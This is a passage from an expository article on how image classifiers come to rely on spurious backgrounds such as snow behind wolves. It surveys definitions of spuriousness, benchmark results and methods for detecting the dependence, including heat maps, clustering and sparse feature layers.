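Each $n_j$ is a fixed direction, $f_j(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the current image, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. As with CRP, a person then names a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

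In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied background cues using Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which most training pictures show water birds on water and land birds on land. Their autoencoder found features for land and water backgrounds, and they report that suppressing selected features improved the model's performance.

They also changed features one at a time and found that, in one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 they examined clearly affected CLIP's output. The rest may not matter, or may matter only in combination, so the output does not necessarily depend on a feature just because people can recognise it. The features are also less sparse than the name suggests. A single image patch typically activated 300 to 700 of them, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

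An engineer can test the name given to a feature by weakening the feature and checking how the classifier's answer changes. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), weakening a feature named for blue feathers changed the answer for a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird. The feature influenced the answer, but the result would look much the same if the feature stood for blue in general. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found that some features of an aircraft classifier matched recognisable aircraft parts. Others had several unrelated meanings, and the method showed only roughly where features occurred.

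Some researchers use a language model to do the naming. In *TExplain*, Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to translate a classifier's features into input for a language model, generated 1,000 sentences per picture and counted the most frequent words. For the water birds in the Waterbirds training set, "water" was more prominent than "bird". This shows that the features contain information about water, as expected for pictures full of it, but not that the label depends on it. The words may also reflect what usually appears together in captions, and Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks for this language-model bias.

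*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits part of CLIP into 4,096 directions, too many to inspect by hand, and describes each with up to five concepts. GPT-5-mini then rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to background or location, and the method removes every direction rated 3 or more. Users don't have to suspect snow in particular, but they still have to decide in advance that backgrounds are the problem. The ratings are based only on the descriptions, so an inaccurate description may lead the method to remove a direction the classifier needs.

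## When reliance on the background is an error

A classifier's dependence on snow is a fault only if the classifier ought to ignore snow. That premise is easy to accept for the rigged husky and wolf photographs but harder for polar bears, which appear on ice in so many photographs because they live there.

### Three definitions and four hard cases

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it results from chance or a common cause rather than from one variable causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Lighting up the night would not change the tide, but the brightness of the night still helps to predict it.

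Few machine-learning researchers use this definition. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers the objection was that the correlation fails on new data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it does harm, and in 53 that a person would not rely on it. Some papers raised several of these objections.

For photographs, these views come down to three definitions of a spurious feature:

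1. Connection: the feature has no meaningful connection with how the data arise. Adebayo and colleagues used this definition in their 2022 study and left the verdict to experts in the subject.
2. Stability: the feature's correlation with the label changes between training and use.
3. Acceptance: the owner of the task would not accept the feature as a reason for the answer.

The table applies them to four cases in which the background is a sensible clue.

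| Case | Is there a meaningful connection? | Is the correlation stable? | Would the owner accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear on ice | Yes, the bears live there | In the wild, but not in zoos | For sorting an archive, but not for an alarm that must spot bears in town |
| Camel in a desert | Yes, people keep camels there | Not if the new photographs show desert cattle | For captioning holiday pictures, but not for counting livestock |
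| Blurred animal that only its surroundings identify | Yes, if they are its habitat | As long as the camera stays in the same area | As a best guess, but not as proof of a rare sighting |
| Sled behind a husky | Yes, people breed huskies to pull sleds | Not for photographs of pets at home | For the label "sled dog", but not for telling a husky from a malamute |

Under the connection definition, none of the four features is spurious, which seems too lenient. Snow has a real connection with wolves, but also with huskies, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. An expert would have to judge whether a feature distinguishes between the labels on the list, not just whether it is connected with one of them.

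The definition based on connection also conflicts with how researchers use the word "shortcut". Taghanaki and colleagues covered up the engine in a picture of a steam locomotive, and the classifier still gave the right label. They describe the smoke and the track as shortcuts, even though the smoke comes out of the locomotive and most people who saw smoke above a railway track would make the same guess.

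Stability is easier to measure, provided that someone specifies where the classifier will be used. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so requiring features to "generalise" means little until researchers say where to, which they rarely do. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, doesn't specify this either in its formal definition, which describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Snow predicted the label perfectly in the 20 husky and wolf photographs, so the definition fits that example only if it refers to other photographs.

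Relying on a stable correlation can still be objectionable. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, a filter for abusive comments learns that comments mentioning certain minorities are often abusive. This is likely to remain true, because those groups receive a lot of abuse, but a filter that relies on it will also delete harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

Acceptance comes closest to what people mean by a bug, and it depends on the label list and the purpose, neither of which is in the photograph. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet in which an angler holds up a tench. The correct label is "tench", and the angler counts as background only because the list has no label for an angler.

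*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a set of test pictures of dogs, bases the distinction on the classifier's behaviour instead. A spurious feature becomes harmful if it alone can trigger a label when the object is absent. The network that labelled empty skies "bird" and empty bamboo forests "dog" would fail this test. However, most classifiers have to choose a label from their list even when nothing on it is in the picture, so "polar bear" may be the best available label for an empty ice floe. A classifier that labels a clear picture of a dog on the ice "polar bear" is more worrying.

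### How much weight the background deserves

Probability theory gives a rough answer to how far a background should influence a label. Suppose wolves and huskies are equally common among the photographs. Let $a$ be the visible appearance of the animal and $b$ the background, and assume that for each kind of animal the two vary independently. Then the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{wolf}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{husky}\mid a,b)} = \frac{P(a\mid \text{wolf})}{P(a\mid \text{husky})}\times\frac{P(b\mid \text{wolf})}{P(b\mid \text{husky})}$$

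If snow is nine times as common behind wolves as behind huskies, the last factor is 9 for a snowy picture. In a sharp photograph of a husky, the animal's appearance might favour "husky" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 100 to 9 for "husky". In a blurred photograph, the appearance might favour "husky" by only 2 to 1, and the combined odds are then 9 to 2 for "wolf". Both answers are the best possible ones as long as the factor of 9 is correct.

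If the classifier is then used in a country where snow is equally common behind both animals, the factor should be 1. The classifier still labels the sharp photograph correctly, but it now labels the blurred one "wolf" when the evidence favours "husky". The 2016 training photographs included no husky on snow. Taken at face value, they make the factor infinite, so no amount of evidence from the animal could outweigh the snow.

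### What the background contributes

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) note in *Noise or Signal* that people use context too, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. Current image models also benefit from the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on black, white or noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, although some of that loss may come from the cutting itself.

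Removing a spurious feature from training can also reduce accuracy. This can happen because the remaining features are too noisy, as with the blurred animal, or because the removal damages useful features too. Khani and Liang show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) that accuracy can fall even when neither reason applies.

Their simplest example has two genuine features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a spurious one, $s$. The quantity to predict is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many formulas fit it, and they assume that training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

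Without $s$, the model learns $y = 2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight, because $z_2$ was zero in the only example. With $s$, it learns $y = z_1 + s$, whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. Substituting for $s$ gives

$$z_1 + s = z_1 + (z_1 + \alpha z_2) = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The correct weight for $z_2$ is 2, so the model with the spurious feature is more accurate whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4. In that range, relying on $s$ gives the model useful information about $z_2$ that its training example could not provide. For other values of $\alpha$, the spurious feature makes the model worse or leaves its error unchanged. The theory covers models with fewer training examples than features, and the husky classifier was such a model.

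Khani and Liang found similar effects in neural networks. One network predicted whether celebrities were wearing lipstick from their photographs and a separate input indicating whether they were wearing earrings. Withholding the earring input reduced overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick. In a related experiment, withholding an input for hair colour made the network rely more on the earrings.

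None of the experiments involved image backgrounds. The earrings also remained visible in the photographs, so the effect of erasing snow from a picture could be quite different. With handwritten digits, the difference between training with and without the spurious feature shrank as the researchers added training data.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

The usual argument against relying on context is that photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that learns the colour of the ground will call a cow in the desert a camel. Bell and Wang trace this example, through a later paper, to *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, a 2018 paper by Beery, Van Horn and Perona. Bersch and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as evidence that models often fail on objects in unusual surroundings.

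A classifier gives no sign when it is used where the background is no longer a reliable cue. The held-out photographs also show cows on grass, so the test could not have revealed the errors that a customer in a dry country gets. Those errors can't be blamed on blur, because they occur on sharp photographs in which the cow is visible.

Classifiers of medical images can make the same error. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study of a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. Heat maps suggested that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, slightly differently at each hospital. The token is medically irrelevant, no doctor would use it to make a diagnosis, and the cue might fail at a fourth hospital. A wrong diagnosis could also harm a patient. All the objections in Bell and Wang's survey apply here, so we can call this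 reliance a fault without first settling on a definition.

### Measuring the dependence in 2020

Xiao and colleagues built a set of tests called ImageNet-9 from ImageNet. They sorted photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds, insects and vehicles, with 450 test photographs per class. They separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. The figures below are for ResNet-50, trained either on all of ImageNet or only on photographs from the nine classes. Random guessing would score about 11%.

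| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background alone | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The difference between the two rows of pasted objects is the best measure of dependence on the background here, because both involve the same cutting and pasting. It is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the other network. Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would greatly overstate the effect, because most of the ImageNet network's 20-point drop occurs even when the new background comes from the right class. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why training on all of ImageNet reduced the dependence. Finer labels helped slightly, and adding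 more photographs of the same classes barely helped.

Two other results from the paper sound more alarming. When the researchers tried many backgrounds for each object and chose the most misleading, a worst case, a network named the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5% of the objects. They also estimate that a network needed the background for about 35% of the photographs, counting those where it was right about the original but wrong about the same object on a random background. That count would also include objects that the network could have recognised on a plain background, and some mistakes caused by cutting the objects out roughly.

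Newer networks of the time were less easily misled by backgrounds. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, networks got better at guessing from the background alone, but they improved faster at recognizing objects shown against the wrong background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a network may not have to give up accuracy to become less sensitive to backgrounds.

### Current models

Six years later the dependence persists. Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on objects pasted into backgrounds of increasing strangeness. To measure strangeness, they used the last layer of ten trained classifiers, which holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each label $i$. The distance between two labels is

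$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which is small if a classifier looks for similar features in both. They put each classifier's distances on a common scale and averaged them. An object's distance from a background is its distance from whatever originally stood there.

Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. The trend was downward for every model, including CLIP, which was trained on captions. When six representative models were shown backgrounds with no object, they still picked the missing object's label from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time on average.

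The decline depends on how one defines distance. It appeared with distances from several kinds of image classifier, but distances based on word meanings gave quite different curves. It also depends on the background. As the mismatch grew, natural scenes mostly lowered accuracy, while scenes with human surroundings more often raised it. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this. If they are right, animal classifiers are more exposed to this decline than classifiers of household objects.

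They also examined a vision transformer's internal processing when it made mistakes. In most of the additional errors on distant backgrounds, few patches of the picture showed any sign of the right object. In another group of errors, many patches individually indicated the right label, but the final answer was wrong. The right label was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. These errors are hard to defend as a sensible use of context, because the network's final answer did not reflect the evidence it had of the object.

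Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested general-purpose models on Waterbirds and on the dog pictures from *Spawrious*. The *Spawrious* pictures are computer-generated and show four breeds in six settings, including snow. In the version below, each breed appears in two settings during training, and the test swaps the settings between breeds. Each cell gives the accuracy for the worst combination of animal and background, then the overall accuracy.

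| Model | Waterbirds | Dog breeds, hardest version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on these pictures | 74.9% / 93.6% | 51.3% / 74.9% |
| SAM 3, which outlines objects named in text | 38.0% / 64.1% | 64.0% / 81.6% |
| CLIP | 31.5% / 60.0% | 79.9% / 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures | 70.6% / 86.5% | 73.8% / 88.9% |

Only the ResNet-50 had trained on these collections. Its Waterbirds training set included 56 water birds on land and 184 land birds on water. When Roder and Schweighofer left out these 240 counterexamples, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

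CLIP did well on the dogs but badly on the birds. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good result to the many dogs in such models' training data and to the lack of a strong natural link between these breeds and settings. Random guessing between "water bird" and "land bird" would be right 50% of the time, so 31.5% on the worst combination indicates a systematic error. The backgrounds could have caused it, but so could a general tendency to prefer one of the two phrases, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the worst combination alone.

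The evidence for Qwen3-VL is clearer, because the researchers tested it with and without a one-sentence instruction to ignore the background. Its accuracy on the birds was significantly lower without the instruction, so the background seems to have influenced its answers. The instruction reduced that influence without any retraining. Neither study covers the largest commercial assistants.

### Where the classifier will work and what its mistakes cost

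Whether relying on a feature does more harm than good depends on how often the feature misleads. In Khani and Liang's experiment, each picture showed two handwritten digits side by side, and a network had to name the left one. The right-hand digit was the same in 90% of the pictures, so it was a useful but spurious clue, much like a background. One version of the network also received the right-hand digit's label. Withholding that label lowered accuracy on matching pairs from 96.6% to 94.8%, but raised it on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%.

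Let $p$ be the share of mismatched pairs where the network will work. If the accuracy for each kind of pair stays the same, removing the clue pays when

$$10.7\,p > 1.8\,(1-p)$$

that is, when more than about 14% of pairs are mismatched. At the original 10%, the network is more accurate with the clue. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on a mismatched pair costs more than about 1.5 times as much as one on a matching pair, removing the clue is worthwhile even at 10%.

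For the husky classifier, the mismatched pairs are huskies on snow and wolves off it. Suppose a picture agency uses it to sort an archive in which nearly all the wolves were photographed in winter and nearly all the huskies indoors. The snow is then a good clue, and an editor can correct a mistake in a few seconds. But if a sheep farmer used the classifier as a wolf alarm, it would miss wolves on green pasture in summer, and the farmer could lose several sheep each time. In midwinter, with snow behind every animal, it would also raise the alarm for the neighbour's husky.

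The agency could reasonably keep the classifier, but the farmer should not buy it, even though the heat map of a wolf on snow could be the same for both customers. To decide whether the classifier's reliance on the background is a bug, an engineer also needs to know how common each combination of animal and background will be, how accurate the classifier is on each, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Overall held-out accuracy doesn't provide any of this information for the farmer's pasture.

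## Finding a background dependence that nobody suspected

An engineer can weigh the drawbacks of relying on snow only after finding out that the classifier relies on it. Someone who already suspects snow can check fairly easily by computing the heat map for "wolf" on a snowy photograph and seeing whether it highlights the snow. An engineer with no suspicion has to look through maps of ordinary photographs and notice something odd, without knowing which photographs, labels or regions to watch.

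### Horses, moles and chest X-rays

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps to study an older type of classifier, which summarises the statistics of small image patches. It had been trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to compare classifiers. The heat maps showed that, on some horse photographs, the classifier relied on a source tag, a line of text stating where the picture came from. The researchers concluded that it would probably fail to detect horses in the real world.

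Nobody had planted the tag, and testing on held-out photographs with the same tags would not have exposed the classifier's dependence on it. The heat maps showed the researchers where to look. They were also easy to interpret, because a line of text is separate from the horse and obviously has nothing to do with it. A patch of snow under a wolf would have been easier to overlook.

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Their average AUC was 85%, meaning that a network scored a random melanoma higher than a random mole 85% of the time. For several images, the Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. In one of these images, a network classified a melanoma as harmless with 99.6% confidence.

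The maps gave the researchers a good reason to suspect the corners, but Young and colleagues don't report cropping or brightening the corners to see whether the output changed. They also found that most maps did not clearly mark anything clinically meaningful, so the corner maps were selected from a confusing set. A second network with the same AUC classified the melanoma correctly with 99.9% confidence and had quite different maps, so each network needs its own check.

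In the third case, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined networks meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and concluded that they use shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. The shortcuts included markers on the X-ray, which, like the source tag, are easy to recognise as irrelevant once a map highlights them. Adebayo and colleagues cite the study as another example of explanations revealing a spurious feature.

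These cases are all published successes. Engineers who looked through maps and missed a fault had nothing to publish, so the cases don't show how often inspection works.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

To measure how often inspection works, researchers need classifiers whose faults they know and the viewer doesn't. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained such classifiers for three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The spurious features were a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In each contaminated training set, the feature appeared with only one label.

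They then checked that the classifiers had learned the fault by adding the feature to pictures that lacked it and counting how often the output switched to the associated label. They called a classifier faulty if the output switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every feature and label.

The study compares maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the 2020 debugging study. Let $S$ be this similarity and $E_f(x)$ the map for classifier $f$ and picture $x$. The ideal map $m$ puts all its weight on the tag. There are three measures:

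$$\text{K-SSD} = S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{tag}}),\, m\bigr)$$

$$\text{CCM} = S\bigl(E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{plain}}),\, E_{\text{clean}}(x_{\text{plain}})\bigr)$$

$$\text{FAM} = S\bigl(E_{\text{clean}}(x_{\text{tag}}),\, E_{\text{faulty}}(x_{\text{tag}})\bigr)$$

K-SSD, the known spurious signal detection measure, applies when an engineer suspects the tag and chooses a picture that has one. It is high if the faulty classifier's map marks the tag. CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, applies when the engineer has only pictures without the tag. It is high if the faulty classifier's maps look normal and so give no cause for concern. FAM, the false alarm measure, is high if both classifiers produce similar maps for a tagged picture, so the map could lead an engineer to suspect a classifier that ignores the tag. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the clean classifier's map directly with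 the ideal map $m$.

These are the results for the dog breeds with the tag:

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the clean classifier's maps scored 0.76 for similarity to a map with all its weight on the tag, and the faulty classifier's maps scored 0.71. By this measure, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned nothing about whether the classifier depended on it. With the other three methods, the faulty classifier scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07.

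The X-ray results are less discouraging. The faulty classifier's maps matched the ideal better with all four methods, by 0.09 to 0.21 for hands and by 0.01 to 0.13 for knees. The scores may also exaggerate the false alarms, because the ideal map is black everywhere except on the tag, and any mostly dark map resembles it somewhat, even if the tag is not bright.

The CCM results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But the researchers describe similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, so a CCM of about 0.4 means that the faulty classifier's maps of ordinary dogs looked rather different from the clean classifier's. This difference would still be of little use to an engineer who has no second classifier for comparison. The measure also doesn't show whether the difference looked like a fault. Two clean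 classifiers might differ just as much, but the study doesn't report a CCM for such a pair.

The maps failed to reveal reliance on the blurred background even when the engineer knew what to look for. K-SSD for the dogs was only 0.29 to 0.35. Gradient maps tend to trace edges, and blurring removes edges. Smooth snow may have the same problem, since it resembles a blurred background more than a printed tag. Other faults have no location in the image. For example, Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

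They conclude that heat maps can confirm that a classifier relies on a visible feature if the engineer already suspects that feature, uses pictures that contain it and computes the map for the label associated with it.

### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether dog classifiers were ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the training pictures that had most influenced an output, or only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

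| Explanation | Clean, unwarned | Clean, warned | Faulty, unwarned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the faulty classifier, and the study concludes that none of the methods was effective for unwarned people. Even among warned people, only those with TCAV scores rejected it.

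The maps still had some effect. People who had not been warned gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without explanations, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. They also gave the clean classifier a 4 with SmoothGrad, so the maps did not simply make them more suspicious of every classifier. A company whose testers went from "probably" to undecided might investigate further, but it could not learn from the ratings what to investigate.

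The warning did not improve the results with SmoothGrad. This is surprising, because the known-feature measure suggests that someone looking for a tag should be able to see it on the map. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse. People who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier higher than the clean one, which is hard to explain except as chance or a reaction to the particular pictures.

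### A classifier that recognises faulty classifiers

People might miss a fault because the maps contain no sign of it, or because the sign is there and they can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these explanations by replacing the person with a second classifier. They trained 200 networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes, 100 with a spurious feature and 100 without. The feature was a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole picture. The second classifier learned from maps of 70 networks of each kind, then had to tell from a single map whether one of the remaining networks was faulty.

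The approach comes from information theory. With equal numbers of maps from faulty and clean networks, the lowest average error that a perfect detector could reach, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of maps. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they have no overlap. Real detectors were usually too imperfect for this estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report the detector's accuracy instead, where 50% corresponds to guessing.

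With integrated gradients, accuracy was 72% to 83% on one collection of flat shapes and 99% to 100% on a collection of coloured three-dimensional ones. On the second collection, it was at least 98% even for pictures that did not contain the spurious feature and had other labels. The researchers could see nothing in those maps that would reveal the fault. They conclude that heat maps often contain a lot of information that people can't perceive about spurious features.

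They also criticise the measures in the 2022 study. In a toy example, maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD and 0.996 on both CCM and FAM, almost the same as maps designed to be perfect. Without a baseline, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a map is good. This makes 0.71 and 0.76 hard to interpret as absolute scores, but comparing them still shows that the clean classifier's maps were no less similar to the ideal.

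The detector was trained on maps from 70 networks with the same fault, each correctly labelled as faulty. An engineer looking for an unknown fault would have no such examples. The clean networks were also trained on different pictures, so the detector might have recognised traces of the altered training set instead of the dependence itself. Networks trained on pictures with stripes added at random, regardless of label, would have been a useful comparison, because the stripes would have been in their training set but would not have helped them predict the labels.

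### The photograph has to contain the snow

In practice, according to Adebayo and colleagues, an engineer inspects maps one photograph at a time and forms a hypothesis. The engineer may notice that the map highlights a spurious feature in the photograph. When the photograph lacks that feature, the engineer must instead notice that something else is wrong with the map, which is much harder. In van Busschbach's reconstruction of the husky experiment, the map for a husky without snow was blank, which would be unlikely to make anyone think of snow.

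Chance alone can keep a rare feature out of sight. If a share $p$ of the photographs contains it, the probability that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen photographs does is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a tag appears on 1% of the photographs, an engineer who looks at ten maps has just under a 10% chance of seeing at least one photograph with the tag, and would need to look at 299 maps to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, a single map that highlights the tag is easy to dismiss as a quirk.

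The map also has to be for the label that the tag is associated with. If that label is "pug", a map for "beagle" might not mark the tag. An engineer who always computes the map for the correct label, instead of the label that the classifier gave, could miss the tag in the pictures where it caused a mistake.

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem in the husky experiment by choosing the ten photographs themselves, and they left it to future work to determine how images should be chosen. Young and colleagues, whose test set had only 400 skin images, expected inspection by eye to become impractical for large collections. Several later methods therefore compute maps or features for a whole collection and give people far fewer things to look at.

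### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues call individual inspection laborious and costly, and introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to make it partly automatic. The idea is that photographs a classifier recognises in the same way should have similar heat maps. The steps are as follows:

1. The software computes a heat map for every photograph with a given label.
2. It reduces each map to a coarse grid by adding up the scores in each cell.
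3. It measures how similar each map is to the others and keeps the strongest links.
4. Spectral clustering divides the maps into groups.
5. A person looks at examples from each group and decides what the classifier is responding to.

Step 4 uses a table $W$, in which $W_{ij}$ is the similarity between maps $i$ and $j$. In its simplest form, the method computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal table containing the sum of each row of $W$. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few weak links, so the person looks for eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

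Suppose there are four maps. The first two have a similarity of 1, as do the last two, and the second and third have a weak similarity of 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four strategies, including detecting a horse and rider, a source tag in upright photographs, and wooden hurdles and similar objects. An engineer could learn this from a few examples per group instead of hundreds of separate maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already identified the classifier's weakness from individual maps, so this was not a blind test.

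Clustering heat maps from a program that plays Atari games also produced groups that corresponded to important phases of play. Clustering the game's pictures directly produced less clear groups. Comparing maps can therefore reveal structure that is harder to see by comparing the images themselves.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a simple demonstration with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape.

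This worked because only half of the zeros were white. In the 2016 training set every wolf had snow, so if the classifier had recognised all of them by the snow, their maps could have formed a single cluster, with no other wolf cluster to compare it to. SpRAy is better suited to a spurious feature that occurs in only some of a label's photographs. Clusters may also depend on where a feature is, since the method compares maps cell by cell. Snow along the bottom of every picture would suit it better than a tag whose position varies.

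*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method to larger collections by plotting each map as a point on a plane, with similar maps close together, so that a person can spot isolated groups. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* provides tools for this and repeats the horse analysis with them. Users can switch between several ways of grouping and arranging the maps, some of which reveal more than others for a given problem. A person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious.

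### Inspecting the network's features instead

Another way to reduce the work is to inspect the features a network uses instead of its photographs. The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes each label's score as a weighted sum of 2,048 features. Nobody can look at all of them for every label. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one that uses far fewer. They fitted the new weights $\beta$ with a penalty on large and numerous weights:

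$$R_\alpha(\beta) = (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1$$

The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. On ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2% with 20 to 30 features per label.

In one test, online workers each saw five of the features the network used for a label, without being told the label, then guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for it. They were right 63% of the time with the reduced layer and 36% with the original. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

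Wong and colleagues also used this approach to discover a fault in a text classifier. Other researchers had retrained the classifier, a filter for abusive comments, to stop treating mentions of religions and other identities as signs of abuse. The features showed that it now treated them as evidence against abuse. Adding the word "christianity" to three abusive comments lowered their scores by only 0.03 to 0.06, but this took them from just above 0.5 to just below it, so the filter let them through. The test confirmed that the retraining had introduced the fault.

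Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, searched for spurious features across many ImageNet labels. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the features of such networks tend to be easier for people to recognise. For label $i$, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the feature's average strength in photographs that the network gives that label, and $w_{i,j}$ is its weight in the score. They selected the five most important features for each of 232 labels, 1,160 in total.

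Five online workers decided whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the feature most, with heat maps, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. The altered versions help when a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered version made it clear that the feature responded to the wires.

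The workers judged 160 of the features, spread over 93 labels, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. A second group of workers checked whether each spurious feature still showed the same thing in a larger set of 65 photographs, by comparing the five strongest and five weakest examples. Most workers said it did for 152 of the 160 features (95%). Researchers could therefore use a few judgements to label thousands of photographs.

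A network that relies on the background may never make a mistake on held-out photographs, so the search did not depend on mistakes. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) correctly. When Singla and Feizi added noise to regions marked as spurious, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on the bird's own features, such as its head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Water usually covers more of the picture than a head does, but they found similar trends when they compared noise of about the same total size.

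The workers decided only whether something was part of the object, so water behind a duck counts as spurious even though ducks live on water.

The method can also miss features. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features in fourth and fifth place than higher up the ranking, so there are probably others below fifth place. They note that the method may not work for properties with no location in the picture. Automatic grouping of image segments can miss features too. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a concept method that uses such grouping, its segmentation step isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

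### Searching in words

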